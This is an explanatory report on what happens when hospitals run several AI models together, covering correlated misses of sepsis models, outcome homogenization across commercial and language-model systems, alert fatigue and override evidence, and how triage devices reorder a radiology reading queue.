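Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can mute the model just when sepsis is about to start. Tufts ran the general version of the software, without adjusting it to local patients. The four systems that Wong and colleagues studied had each adjusted theirs, and their areas under the curve were 0.75 to 0.85 in an analysis of individual predictions over a 12-hour window. Their staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the window. The earlier calculation for ten models assumed that each model scored a patient only once.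 If the models kept rescoring patients, they could flag far more than 40% of healthy patients over a long stay.

Two findings about the Epic models also suggest why misses might coincide. The second version gives no usable score in a patient's first hour until the complete blood count result arrives. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria during that gap. Another model that needs the same blood count would probably miss those patients too. The first version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If other models also have difficulty detecting sepsis in such patients, the same people will get no alert from any of them. A comparison between hospitals can't confirm this because it doesn't identify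 the patients the model missed.

### How far the flags of real models overlap

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured overlap directly in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, though their aim was to make trials of updated models cheaper by reusing data on patients whom the old and new versions both rate as high-risk. They took the 5% of cases that a newer model rated most at risk and measured what share of these an older model also placed in its top 5%. By chance alone, the overlap would be 5%.

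| Data | Older and newer model | What they predict | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | ImgOnly DL, Mirai | Both cancer risk | 46.6% |
| Mammograms | AI-Density, Mirai | Breast density; cancer risk | 2.5% |
| Heart tracings | ResNet, S4-ECG | Both major cardiac events | 49.6% |
| Heart tracings | SEER, S4-ECG | Long-term cardiovascular death; major cardiac events | 14.2% |
| Intensive care records | GRU-Dynamic, GRU-Full | Both sepsis within six hours | 64.8% |
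| Intensive care records | LSTM-Full, GRU-Full | Both sepsis within six hours | 52.3% |

The overlap figures of 49.6% for models with the same endpoint and 14.2% for models with different endpoints apply only to the heart tracings. SEER differed from the other models in its training data as well as its endpoint. The mammogram models allow a cleaner comparison because one team developed all three on a single dataset. Their overlap fell from 46.6% to 2.5%, less than chance would produce, when the older model predicted breast density instead of cancer.

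For sepsis, agreement between models depended more on the type of network than on the patient details it received. GRU-Full agreed more often with GRU-Dynamic, the same type of network without the demographic information, than with LSTM-Full, a different type of network with the same inputs as GRU-Full.

Even with the same endpoint, about half of the patients in one heart model's top 5% were not in the other's. A hospital that ran both would flag about 7.5% of its patients rather than 5%. An overlap of 49.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between the two models' flags, which is close to the middle column of the sepsis table above. However, that table concerns errors, while Nercessian and colleagues counted all flags, right and wrong. Two good models should overlap a good deal because they both find the patients who are ill. The pairs are also successive models for one disease,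 and a hospital would normally replace the older with the newer. The study is therefore good evidence of how far flags coincide, but only weak evidence about misses.

### People whom every system fails

Measuring joint misses requires the right answer for each case and the output of every model on it. Most studies that have both come from outside medicine, and from a debate about what happens when many employers or lenders depend on the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave a name to one possible consequence. Outcome homogenization is the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with, such as a rejection from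 every employer. Their measure for individuals is

*H* = (share of people whom all the models fail) / (product of the models' separate failure rates).

*H* is 1 if failures are independent. For two models that each miss 10%, it reaches 10 when they miss exactly the same people.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for such failures in commercial products. It used an audit that ran the same 11 datasets through systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies each year from 2020 to 2022. The tasks were recognizing spoken commands, recognizing emotions in faces, and judging whether a text is positive or negative, with three competing systems for each. The table shows four of the datasets. The column for independent errors is the product of the three systems' error rates.

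| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

In all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On many of them, the joint failure rate was about half the best system's error rate, so when the best system failed someone, there was roughly an even chance that the other two did too. The ratio *H* needs to be interpreted carefully because it grows very large when error rates are low. It is about 5 for DIGIT and about 260 for FLUENT, although all three systems failed on a far smaller share of the FLUENT recordings.

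Improving one system did little to reduce the failures shared by all three. When a system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors got wrong, though such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Amazon's text system became more accurate on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its answers on 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but it also made new errors on 78 others, which all three then got wrong.

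### Why errors coincide

Some cases are harder than others. In one of the face datasets, Toups and colleagues found more joint failures on pictures whose emotion human labellers disagreed about, but all three systems also failed on some pictures that nearly all labellers agreed on. They estimated that difficulty alone could explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of all cases were around three and a half times as hard as the average.

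They also examined 656 photographs of skin lesions that biopsies had shown to be malignant or benign. Two AI models tended to err on the same photographs, and two board-certified dermatologists did so even more. The models' errors looked independent on the photographs that both dermatologists judged correctly, but tended to coincide on those that both dermatologists got wrong. If this holds elsewhere, a doctor who checks a model's output gives the least protection on the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong.

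The skin-lesion models' joint errors also varied with skin tone, while the dermatologists' did not vary significantly. For the darkest skin tones, both models failed on the same picture 8.2 percentage points more often than if their errors had been independent, and for the lightest, 1.5 points less often. A report on either model alone could show lower accuracy for dark skin, but not that a second opinion from the other model would help those patients less.

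Shared training data is another cause, which Bommasani and colleagues tested. They used German loan records and US census responses to train models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone is employed and whether the same person has health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on separate samples of the same population. Error rates were almost identical, but the models that shared records generally failed the same individuals more often. In the census data, this effect was strong for individuals but hardly present for racial groups, so an audit by racial group would have overlooked most of it.

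Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. On photographs of celebrities, models that Bommasani and colleagues trained from scratch had more joint failures than models adapted from a common foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks). The researchers had expected the reverse. They suspect that the scratch models all picked up the quirks of one small dataset, while the foundation model's much broader training protected the models adapted from it. A hospital therefore can't infer from a common supplier alone that two models will fail the same patients, but it can find out by calculating *H* for its own patients.

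### Language models that make the same mistakes

Using products from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% of the time on another. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time on the first set and 13% of the time on the second. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had publicly said the two were related.

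This measure is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't give the share of questions that both got wrong, which is needed to calculate combined misses. But it is directly relevant to using one language model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a strong model grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A second language model that checks an AI-written note for a hospital may likewise approve errors that it would have made.

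Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Twenty firms each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm drew its model at random from a pool of 20, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected as poor candidates.

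The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeated the comparison of errors with newer models in a test of résumé screening. When Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose a candidate, they agreed on more than 75% of their shared errors, compared with 50% by chance. When the models could also decline to choose, agreement across the models tested was below the chance level of a third. The correlation between models' errors can thus depend on the answers a system permits, as well as on the models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) examines theoretically how far training can limit the joint error of predictors that are each accurate.

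### Whether one shared model is worse than several

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the overall quality of decisions can fall when everyone uses the most accurate model available and so shares some errors. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, using either their own human evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the next name on the same list. With its own evaluator, it would have an independent list, and its first choice might still be available.

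The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then does better with its own evaluator, because an independent first choice is worth more than second place on a shared list.
2. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a level of accuracy at which that firm would do equally well either way.
3. At that level, the firm would do better still if its rival also used a human evaluator, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm.

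Just above that level, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, but the two together hire worse people than they would have with human evaluators. The result depends on two conditions about ranking errors, and it doesn't hold if the algorithm is accurate enough.

The first step has a close equivalent on a ward, but the third doesn't, because models there don't compete for patients. Suppose a rapid-response team has time to see two patients. It could visit the top two on one model's list, or the top patient on each of two lists from equally accurate models (going to the next name if both lists start with the same patient). Under the first of Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions, using two lists works better on average.

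Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that critics overstate the dangers of monoculture. He and Hedden point out that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left over whether or not the firms share a ranking. If every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate is left over in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones, which is a third of the time in either case. The simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this. When they limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest model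 from each AI company, although the latest models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models.

Whether this argument applies to a hospital depends on what the model decides. If ten patients need intensive care and there are six beds, four will go without whichever models the hospital uses. Correct diagnoses aren't limited in this way, so when every model misses one patient's sepsis, no other patient benefits. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if each firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, separate algorithms would leave fewer people out, but they set this case aside for hiring because it would require extra jobs. Sepsis alerts do use a threshold, so a varied set of models should leave fewer sick patients without an alert, but it will also raise false alarms for more healthy ones.

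Hedden and Raghavan also note that several algorithms can be combined into an ensemble that does at least as well as the separate algorithms. They doubt whether this is practical in hiring. In a hospital, an ensemble of two sepsis models could raise one alert instead of two, and staff could validate it like any single model.

They also argue that a shared model may make discrimination and other faults easier to find and remove. The Epic model partly supports this. Tests at a few hospitals exposed weaknesses that mattered to hundreds, and Epic's second version outperformed the first at all four of the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. But each customer still had to switch to the new version. In August 2025, three years after it came out, 95 organizations were using it to predict sepsis, and more than 100 still used the original.

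## Alert fatigue and the response to each added alert

How a person responds to a model's alert may depend on how many other alerts they have already seen. Alert fatigue is a fall in response to alerts caused by their number, repetition or low relevance. Researchers usually measure it through overrides, in which a clinician dismisses an alert, rightly or wrongly, without doing what it suggests. An alert that the clinician acts on counts as accepted.

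If adding an alert makes clinicians respond less to existing ones, two of a hospital's models can interfere with each other even when they look for unrelated conditions in different patients, because the same nurse or doctor responds to both. A new fall alert could then make a sepsis alert less useful without changing the sepsis model's sensitivity or specificity.

Most of the research concerns alerts triggered by fixed rules, such as drug interaction warnings and vaccine reminders, so applying it to AI risk scores takes some extrapolation. It also leaves out bedside monitor alarms. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that researchers should treat alerts and alarms separately, because they come from different sources and call for different responses. But the same nurse handles both, so counting only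 alerts understates the number of interruptions.

### Overload and desensitization

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, so they miss or dismiss alerts that matter. The second is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

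If overload is the main cause of alert fatigue, adding a model can weaken the response to every other deployed model at once. If desensitization is the only cause, the response to each alert declines independently, so a new alert doesn't affect the response to the others. Cutting uninformative alerts should help with overload, while changing the look of an old alert should help with desensitization.

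Adding a model can lead clinicians to ignore more alerts even when they aren't tired. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency of people to respond to a signal about as often as it is right. Suppose a sepsis model raises 10 alerts a week, of which 5 are right (the numbers are invented). The hospital adds a second model with similar-looking alerts, which raises 40 a week, of which 4 are right. Now 9 of the 50 alerts are right, or 18%. A clinician who can't tell the two models' alerts apart, and who matches responses to reliability, would go from acting on half of the sepsis alerts to fewer than one in five.

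Clinicians can often tell alerts apart, so a bad alert is less likely to make them ignore a good one. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites. Many recognized an alert from its title, color or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, and they often didn't think of this as fatigue. Others overlooked alerts entirely, or found it tiring to work out what an alert meant. Some described becoming desensitized over time. One doctor said they stopped clicking through alerts after making an error, but started again once nothing had gone wrong for a while. Both mechanisms appear in the doctors' accounts, though interviews can't measure how much one more alert changes what a doctor does.

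### A study of 112 primary care clinicians

Ancker and colleagues tried to measure alert fatigue using records from a network of community health centers in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 drug alerts about interactions and allergies. Over 430,803 patient encounters, they averaged about three reminders and slightly less than one drug alert per encounter. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

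The researchers calculated each clinician's acceptance rate and compared clinicians, adjusting for other differences such as how many illnesses their patients had. The table shows the results for reminders.

| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per encounter | 30% lower | 18% to 40% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats | 10% lower | 5% to 14% lower |
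| 100 more encounters a year | 1% higher | 0% to 2% higher |
| One more drug alert per encounter | 91% higher | 39% to 164% higher |

These are relative changes, so a fall of 30% takes an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. By this estimate, a clinician for whom 40% of reminders are repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one for whom 20% are. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, and 52% when they had accepted it.

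The amount of work made no measurable difference to reminder acceptance, whether the researchers counted patients or encounters. But an annual total is a poor measure of how rushed a particular visit was, and they had no data on interruptions or time pressure. Clinicians with sicker patients accepted fewer reminders, but after adjustment this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

To look for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. They suspect this was because more of those patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere later in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and other studies have found a decline. In one that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting for a clinical trial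 fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The last row of the table does not fit well with the idea that all alerts draw on one pool of attention. If they did, clinicians who received more drug alerts should have accepted fewer reminders, but they accepted more. Clinicians who received more reminders also accepted more of their drug alerts. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many medicines, may explain the first result. Another possibility is that clinicians dismissed nearly all drug alerts by reflex, so these alerts took very little attention. Either way, the study gives much stronger evidence for interference between reminders than between different kinds of alert, and a hospital's models often produce different kinds.

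### How one more alert could cost more than it adds

The 30% figure allows a rough calculation of what happens as reminders accumulate. Suppose a clinician who sees one reminder per visit accepts it 40% of the time, and each added reminder lowers the acceptance of all of them by 30%. With *n* reminders per visit, the number accepted in 100 visits is

100 × *n* × 0.4 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹.

| Reminders per visit | Acceptance rate | Accepted per 100 visits |
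|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 |
| 2 | 28% | 56 |
| 3 | 20% | 59 |
| 4 | 14% | 55 |
| 5 | 10% | 48 |
| 6 | 7% | 40 |

The total number of acceptances peaks at three reminders and then drops, and six reminders lead to no more acceptances than one. Adding a fourth reminder gains about 14 acceptances per 100 visits but loses about 18 across the first three. If the first reminder is the important one, the loss begins with the second, which lowers acceptance of the first from 40% to 28%.

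The third reminder has an acceptance rate of about 20% but adds only 3 accepted reminders per 100 visits to the total. A hospital that judged each reminder by its own acceptance rate would not notice this. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who receive, approve or build alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A member of the information systems team there described 20% acceptance as the mark of a really good alert, a standard the third reminder would meet.

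This calculation treats a correlation across clinicians as causal, but nobody in the study gave clinicians extra reminders to test the effect. Low acceptance could itself lead to more reminders, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may appear again at the next visit.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. At the ends of the confidence interval, the total number of accepted reminders would peak at two reminders or at five. The total might also never fall. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit, each added reminder would lower the acceptance rate but leave the total unchanged. Clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 reminders per encounter. With a fixed number accepted, going from 3.2 to 4.2 would lower the rate by 24%, which is within the study's confidence interval. The new reminder would still take the place of older ones, but it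 would not reduce the total.

### How many alerts hospitals produce

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, counted alerts at Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023. The record system generated 51,132,636 alert events in the hospital setting, from about 3,125 different alerts. Of these events, 92.7% were passive (such as an icon or a flag) or never appeared on a screen. The other 3.7 million, about 20,000 a day across the health system, were interruptive, meaning that a message popped up and the user had to respond.

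Of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode these eleven about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. The most frequent, which asks doctors to verify the medicines a patient was taking before admission, appeared 303,166 times and led to action 3,643 times, or about once in 83 appearances. It often appeared because a doctor had opened the medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. About half of the interruptions came from alerts that existed at least partly to meet regulations. These figures exclude warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies, so the total number of alerts was higher.

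One of the eleven alerts shows how the load can change without a change to any software. It warned staff when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. In April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19, this alert suddenly began to appear far more often, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost 10% of all overrides. Technical staff found no fault in its logic. The alert had been designed for infection control administrators, and Mayo had later extended it to bedside nurses, who felt the task was not theirs. Any other alert those nurses received that month had to compete with it for their attention, though the other alert's own settings had not changed.

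Khan and Schnipper also cite two earlier studies. In one, critical care patients generated about 100 alerts a day. In the other, interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month among the inpatients of a large academic health system and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or slightly under five seconds per alert. That is little time for a large health system, so any harm from the alerts probably comes more from broken concentration and missed warnings than from the seconds spent closing them.

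### Where the figure of 49% to 96% comes from

Articles on alert fatigue often report that clinicians override 49% to 96% of alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of research published up to the end of 2004. Later papers sometimes credit it to someone else. For example, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) cites a review from 2014.

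The original range is narrower than its later use suggests. It comes from nine studies and covers only drug safety alerts shown while a doctor is prescribing. It gives the spread of results across different kinds of drug alert, not an estimate of a typical rate. The reviewers also set aside some lower figures. Doctors in one hospital overrode only 27% of serious overdose warnings, and a Montreal study found override rates of 35% for drug interactions and 43% for contraindications. The reviewers thought the Montreal rates were low because the researchers had counted some similar alerts in a separate category.

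Override rates have remained high for drug interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors in one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. But Massmann and colleagues found that clinicians accepted an alert about painkillers such as ibuprofen in 62.6% of its 2,361 appearances. That alert was for patients whose genes make them slow to clear these drugs. No single override rate describes alerts in general, and the old range doesn't predict how staff will respond to a new AI model.

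### Whether more alerts go with more overrides

If volume drives overrides, places with more alerts should have higher override rates. The 2006 review looked for this pattern and didn't find it. Six of its studies reported both figures:

| Setting | Alerts per 100 orders | Alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle, hospital | 11 | 78% |
| New York, hospital | 11 | 68% |
| Boston, primary care | 14 | 94% |
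| Birmingham, hospital | 20 | 90% |
| Montreal, primary care | 30 | 55% |
| Amsterdam, hospital | 36 | 90% |

The correlation between the two columns is close to zero. Van der Sijs and colleagues noted that there may have been too few studies to show a relationship. Ancker and colleagues cite a later study by Bryant and colleagues of drug interaction alerts, which also found no correlation between volume and override rate.

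These findings are evidence against the rule that more alerts always mean more overrides. They don't show what happens when one hospital adds an alert, because the six settings also differed in their software, their doctors and the quality of their alerts. A hospital with many good alerts could have a lower override rate than one with a few bad ones. The comparison by Ancker and colleagues is less affected by such differences, since all 112 clinicians worked for one organization and used the same record system.

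### Overrides that were clinically right

A second problem with the evidence is that many overrides are good decisions. In two studies in the 2006 review, 36% to 39% of alerts were false positives. In the Boston primary care study, reviewers looked at cases in which a doctor had overridden a valid alert, and agreed with the doctor 95.6% of the time. Three studies found that 2% to 6% of overrides preceded an adverse event. Of the two that also checked whether the events were preventable, one found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides and the other found none.

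Other reviewers have judged a smaller share of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers judged 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and considered 68.2% appropriate. The share also varies with the type of alert. Research described in Fierce Healthcare's *Study* article found that 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of alerts about drugs and kidney function were.

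An override rate is a poor measure of harm. If a hospital adds a model that raises many false alarms, the override rate will rise even if staff judge every alert correctly. The claim about added alerts is about wrong overrides, where a clinician dismisses a warning that deserved action.

Very few studies measure whether wrong overrides increase with the number of other alerts. The closest is one by Miller and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues summarize. Expert reviewers examined patients' charts to identify inappropriate overrides of interaction warnings for the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts the clinician received at the same time. The study was small and observational, but it measured the relevant outcome, and its result fits the claim. So does the result of a trial outside hospital software, which compared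 email, fax and text as ways of sending public health messages. The odds that recipients could recall a message fell by 41% for each additional message per week.

### AI alerts followed by better outcomes

Some hospitals have added an AI alert to wards that already had many alerts, and their patients then did better. Nahass and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2026) studied the Epic Deterioration Index, a model that estimates every 15 minutes whether an inpatient is about to become seriously ill. They covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. Deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the alert, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, according to Choose New Jersey's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patient Deterioration*. Without adjustment the odds fell by about 24%, so part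 of the improvement reflects differences between the patients treated before and after the change.

When a patient reached the highest risk category, the software notified the hospital's rapid response team, which goes to patients in sudden decline. Xi (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* that the teams went out more often. Quoted in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers credit the whole program, including staff training and greater awareness, and not the algorithm alone. Rapid response teams may also be exposed to fewer of the ward's other alerts than bedside nurses are.

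Stanford Hospital instead used the same model to alert a patient's nurse and doctor at the same time, so that they would discuss the case. Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, analysed 9,938 patients on four general medicine units. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those who scored just below it. Because the two groups should be almost equally ill, a difference in outcomes is probably due to the alert. Among 963 patients near the threshold, those above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team or intensive care, or to have a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

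The model was not especially accurate. Before introducing it, Stanford calculated that about 20% of the patients it flagged deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours. Armitage (2024), in *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration*, reports that staff were concerned about alert fatigue. In a comparison of early-warning scores by Edelson (2024), the Epic Deterioration Index was among the worst, with an area under the curve of 0.808. The best model reached 0.895, and the National Early Warning Score, which doesn't use AI, 0.831. How a hospital organizes its response seems to matter at least as much as the score.

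These two studies are good evidence against the view that staff who already get thousands of alerts can't benefit from another. They are much weaker evidence about the effect on existing alerts, because neither was designed to measure whether nurses answered fall or medication alerts less often afterwards. The New Jersey study's figures would reflect some of any resulting harm if it contributed to deaths among high-risk patients, but they would not include harm to patients the model rated as low-risk.

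The Stanford comparison is also weakened because the patients just above and just below the threshold were on the same four units, under the same staff. If an alert made nurses spend more time with one patient and less with another whose score was slightly lower, the first patient would do better and the second worse. The whole difference would appear in the study as a benefit of the alert.

### A randomized trial of kidney-injury alerts

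Randomized trials of alerts have had less encouraging results. Wilson and colleagues (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, BMJ, 2021) tested a pop-up that told clinicians a patient had acute kidney injury and offered a set of suitable orders. They randomized 6,030 inpatients with the condition at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health system to the alert or to usual care. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual care group had died, started dialysis or had their kidney injury worsen. The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

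The results differed between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 13% of the patients, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% under usual care. The researchers could not explain the difference. The subgroup is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that an accurate alert is harmless.

The trial can't show whether the alert tired the clinicians who received it. The researchers randomized patients, so the same doctors could treat patients in both groups. If the pop-ups made those doctors less attentive to their other alerts, both groups would suffer equally and the comparison would show no difference. Any trial that assigns an alert patient by patient has this limitation. To detect fatigue, researchers would have to give the alert to only some clinicians or wards, then compare how the two groups responded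 to their existing alerts.

### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

If adding alerts lowers the response to the others, removing some should raise it. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts. But the rate could have fallen that much without any change in how the pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts. Suppose they originally saw 100 alerts and overrode 93. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, and accept the same 7 as before. The lower override rate supports the claim only if the pharmacists accepted more of the alerts that remained.

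Better evidence would compare the response to particular alerts before and after the hospital changed the others. Khan and Schnipper cite work by Paterno and colleagues on tiering, which means sorting drug interaction alerts by severity and displaying them accordingly. With tiering, clinicians accepted more of both the severe and the moderate alerts. This is closer to what the claim predicts, but tiering changes how the severe alerts look as well as the number of minor ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer alerts.

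In another case, acceptance did not improve after alerts were reduced. In April 2023 Sanford Health, the system that Massmann and colleagues studied, stopped showing its painkiller alerts in surgical areas, partly to limit fatigue. Clinicians accepted 66% of the alerts in 2022, 62% in 2023 and 60% in 2024, and the differences between years were not statistically significant. A change to one family of alerts may have been too small to matter to clinicians who received many others.

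Repeated alerts are the most obvious ones to remove. Isaac, Weissman and Davis (2009), in *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, found that the odds of a clinician accepting an interaction alert were 0.03 times as high if the patient had already taken the drug. For example, if clinicians accepted 20% of alerts about new drugs, they would accept fewer than 1% of alerts about drugs the patient had already taken. In the Sanford data, clinicians accepted 96.1% of alerts for patients who had not been prescribed these painkillers before and 25.1% for those with a prescription in the previous 409 days. Massmann and colleagues suggest letting clinicians silence the alert for about a year.

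Removing alerts has its own risks. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs and colleagues later considered turning off often-overridden drug alerts across a whole hospital. They found this problematic because doctors differed in what they knew about drugs, and departments differed in how closely they monitored patients. An alert that a specialist dismisses every time may be new information to a junior doctor in another department. Even Mayo's alert about unverified medicines, which was overridden 99% of the time, led to action 3,643 times in six months, and some of those actions might not have happened without it.

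Hospitals seldom remove alerts. The information systems team that Khan and Schnipper describe meets monthly to review alerts with very low acceptance, usually 1% or less. It retires at most two a month, out of thousands. At that rate, retiring 1,000 alerts would take more than 40 years. The team has to take each proposal back to the committee that originally asked for the alert, and the committee is often reluctant to give it up. Safety leaders worry more about a missed warning than an unnecessary one, and a new alert is cheaper than hiring staff or changing a procedure. The clinicians who have to deal with all the alerts have little say in which ones are kept.

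## Triage devices that share one reading queue

An AI-triage device changes the order of a radiologist's reading list, unlike an alert, which staff can ignore. Many radiology departments read scans in order of arrival, except those a doctor has marked urgent. The device checks each new scan of the kind it covers and moves suspicious ones up the list. The radiologist still has to read every scan, so if a flagged scan jumps ahead of six others, its patient waits six reading times less and the other six patients each wait one reading time longer.

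### Waiting times in a simple queue

Suppose one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time. Scans arrive at random, and reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reads and a few long ones. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand before opening a flagged one. If *S* is the average reading time and *ρ* is the load (the share of time the radiologist is busy), the average wait with no device is

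*ρS* / (1 − *ρ*) = (0.8 × 10) / 0.2 = 40 minutes.

If devices flag a share *P* of all scans, the average waits become

- flagged scans: *ρS* / (1 − *ρP*)
- unflagged scans: *ρS* / ((1 − *ρP*) × (1 − *ρ*))

The top line, *ρS*, is 8 minutes, the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one. A flagged scan then waits only for earlier flagged scans. An unflagged scan waits for everything already on the list and for any flagged scans that arrive while it waits.

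| Share of scans flagged | Wait if flagged (minutes) | Wait if unflagged (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 40 |
| 15% | 9.1 | 45.5 | 40 |
| 45% | 12.5 | 62.5 | 40 |

The overall average stays at 40 minutes because the devices don't change the amount of reading. In the second row, for example, 15% of 9.1 plus 85% of 45.5 comes to 40. The devices can still do a lot of good if waiting time matters more to the flagged patients than to the others. They do harm when an unflagged scan shows something urgent.

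The last row could describe three devices that each flag a different 15% of scans. One device alone adds about 5.5 minutes to an unflagged scan's wait. Three add 22.5 minutes, more than the 16 or so they would add if the effects simply added up. Patients flagged by the first device also wait a little longer, 12.5 minutes instead of 9.1.

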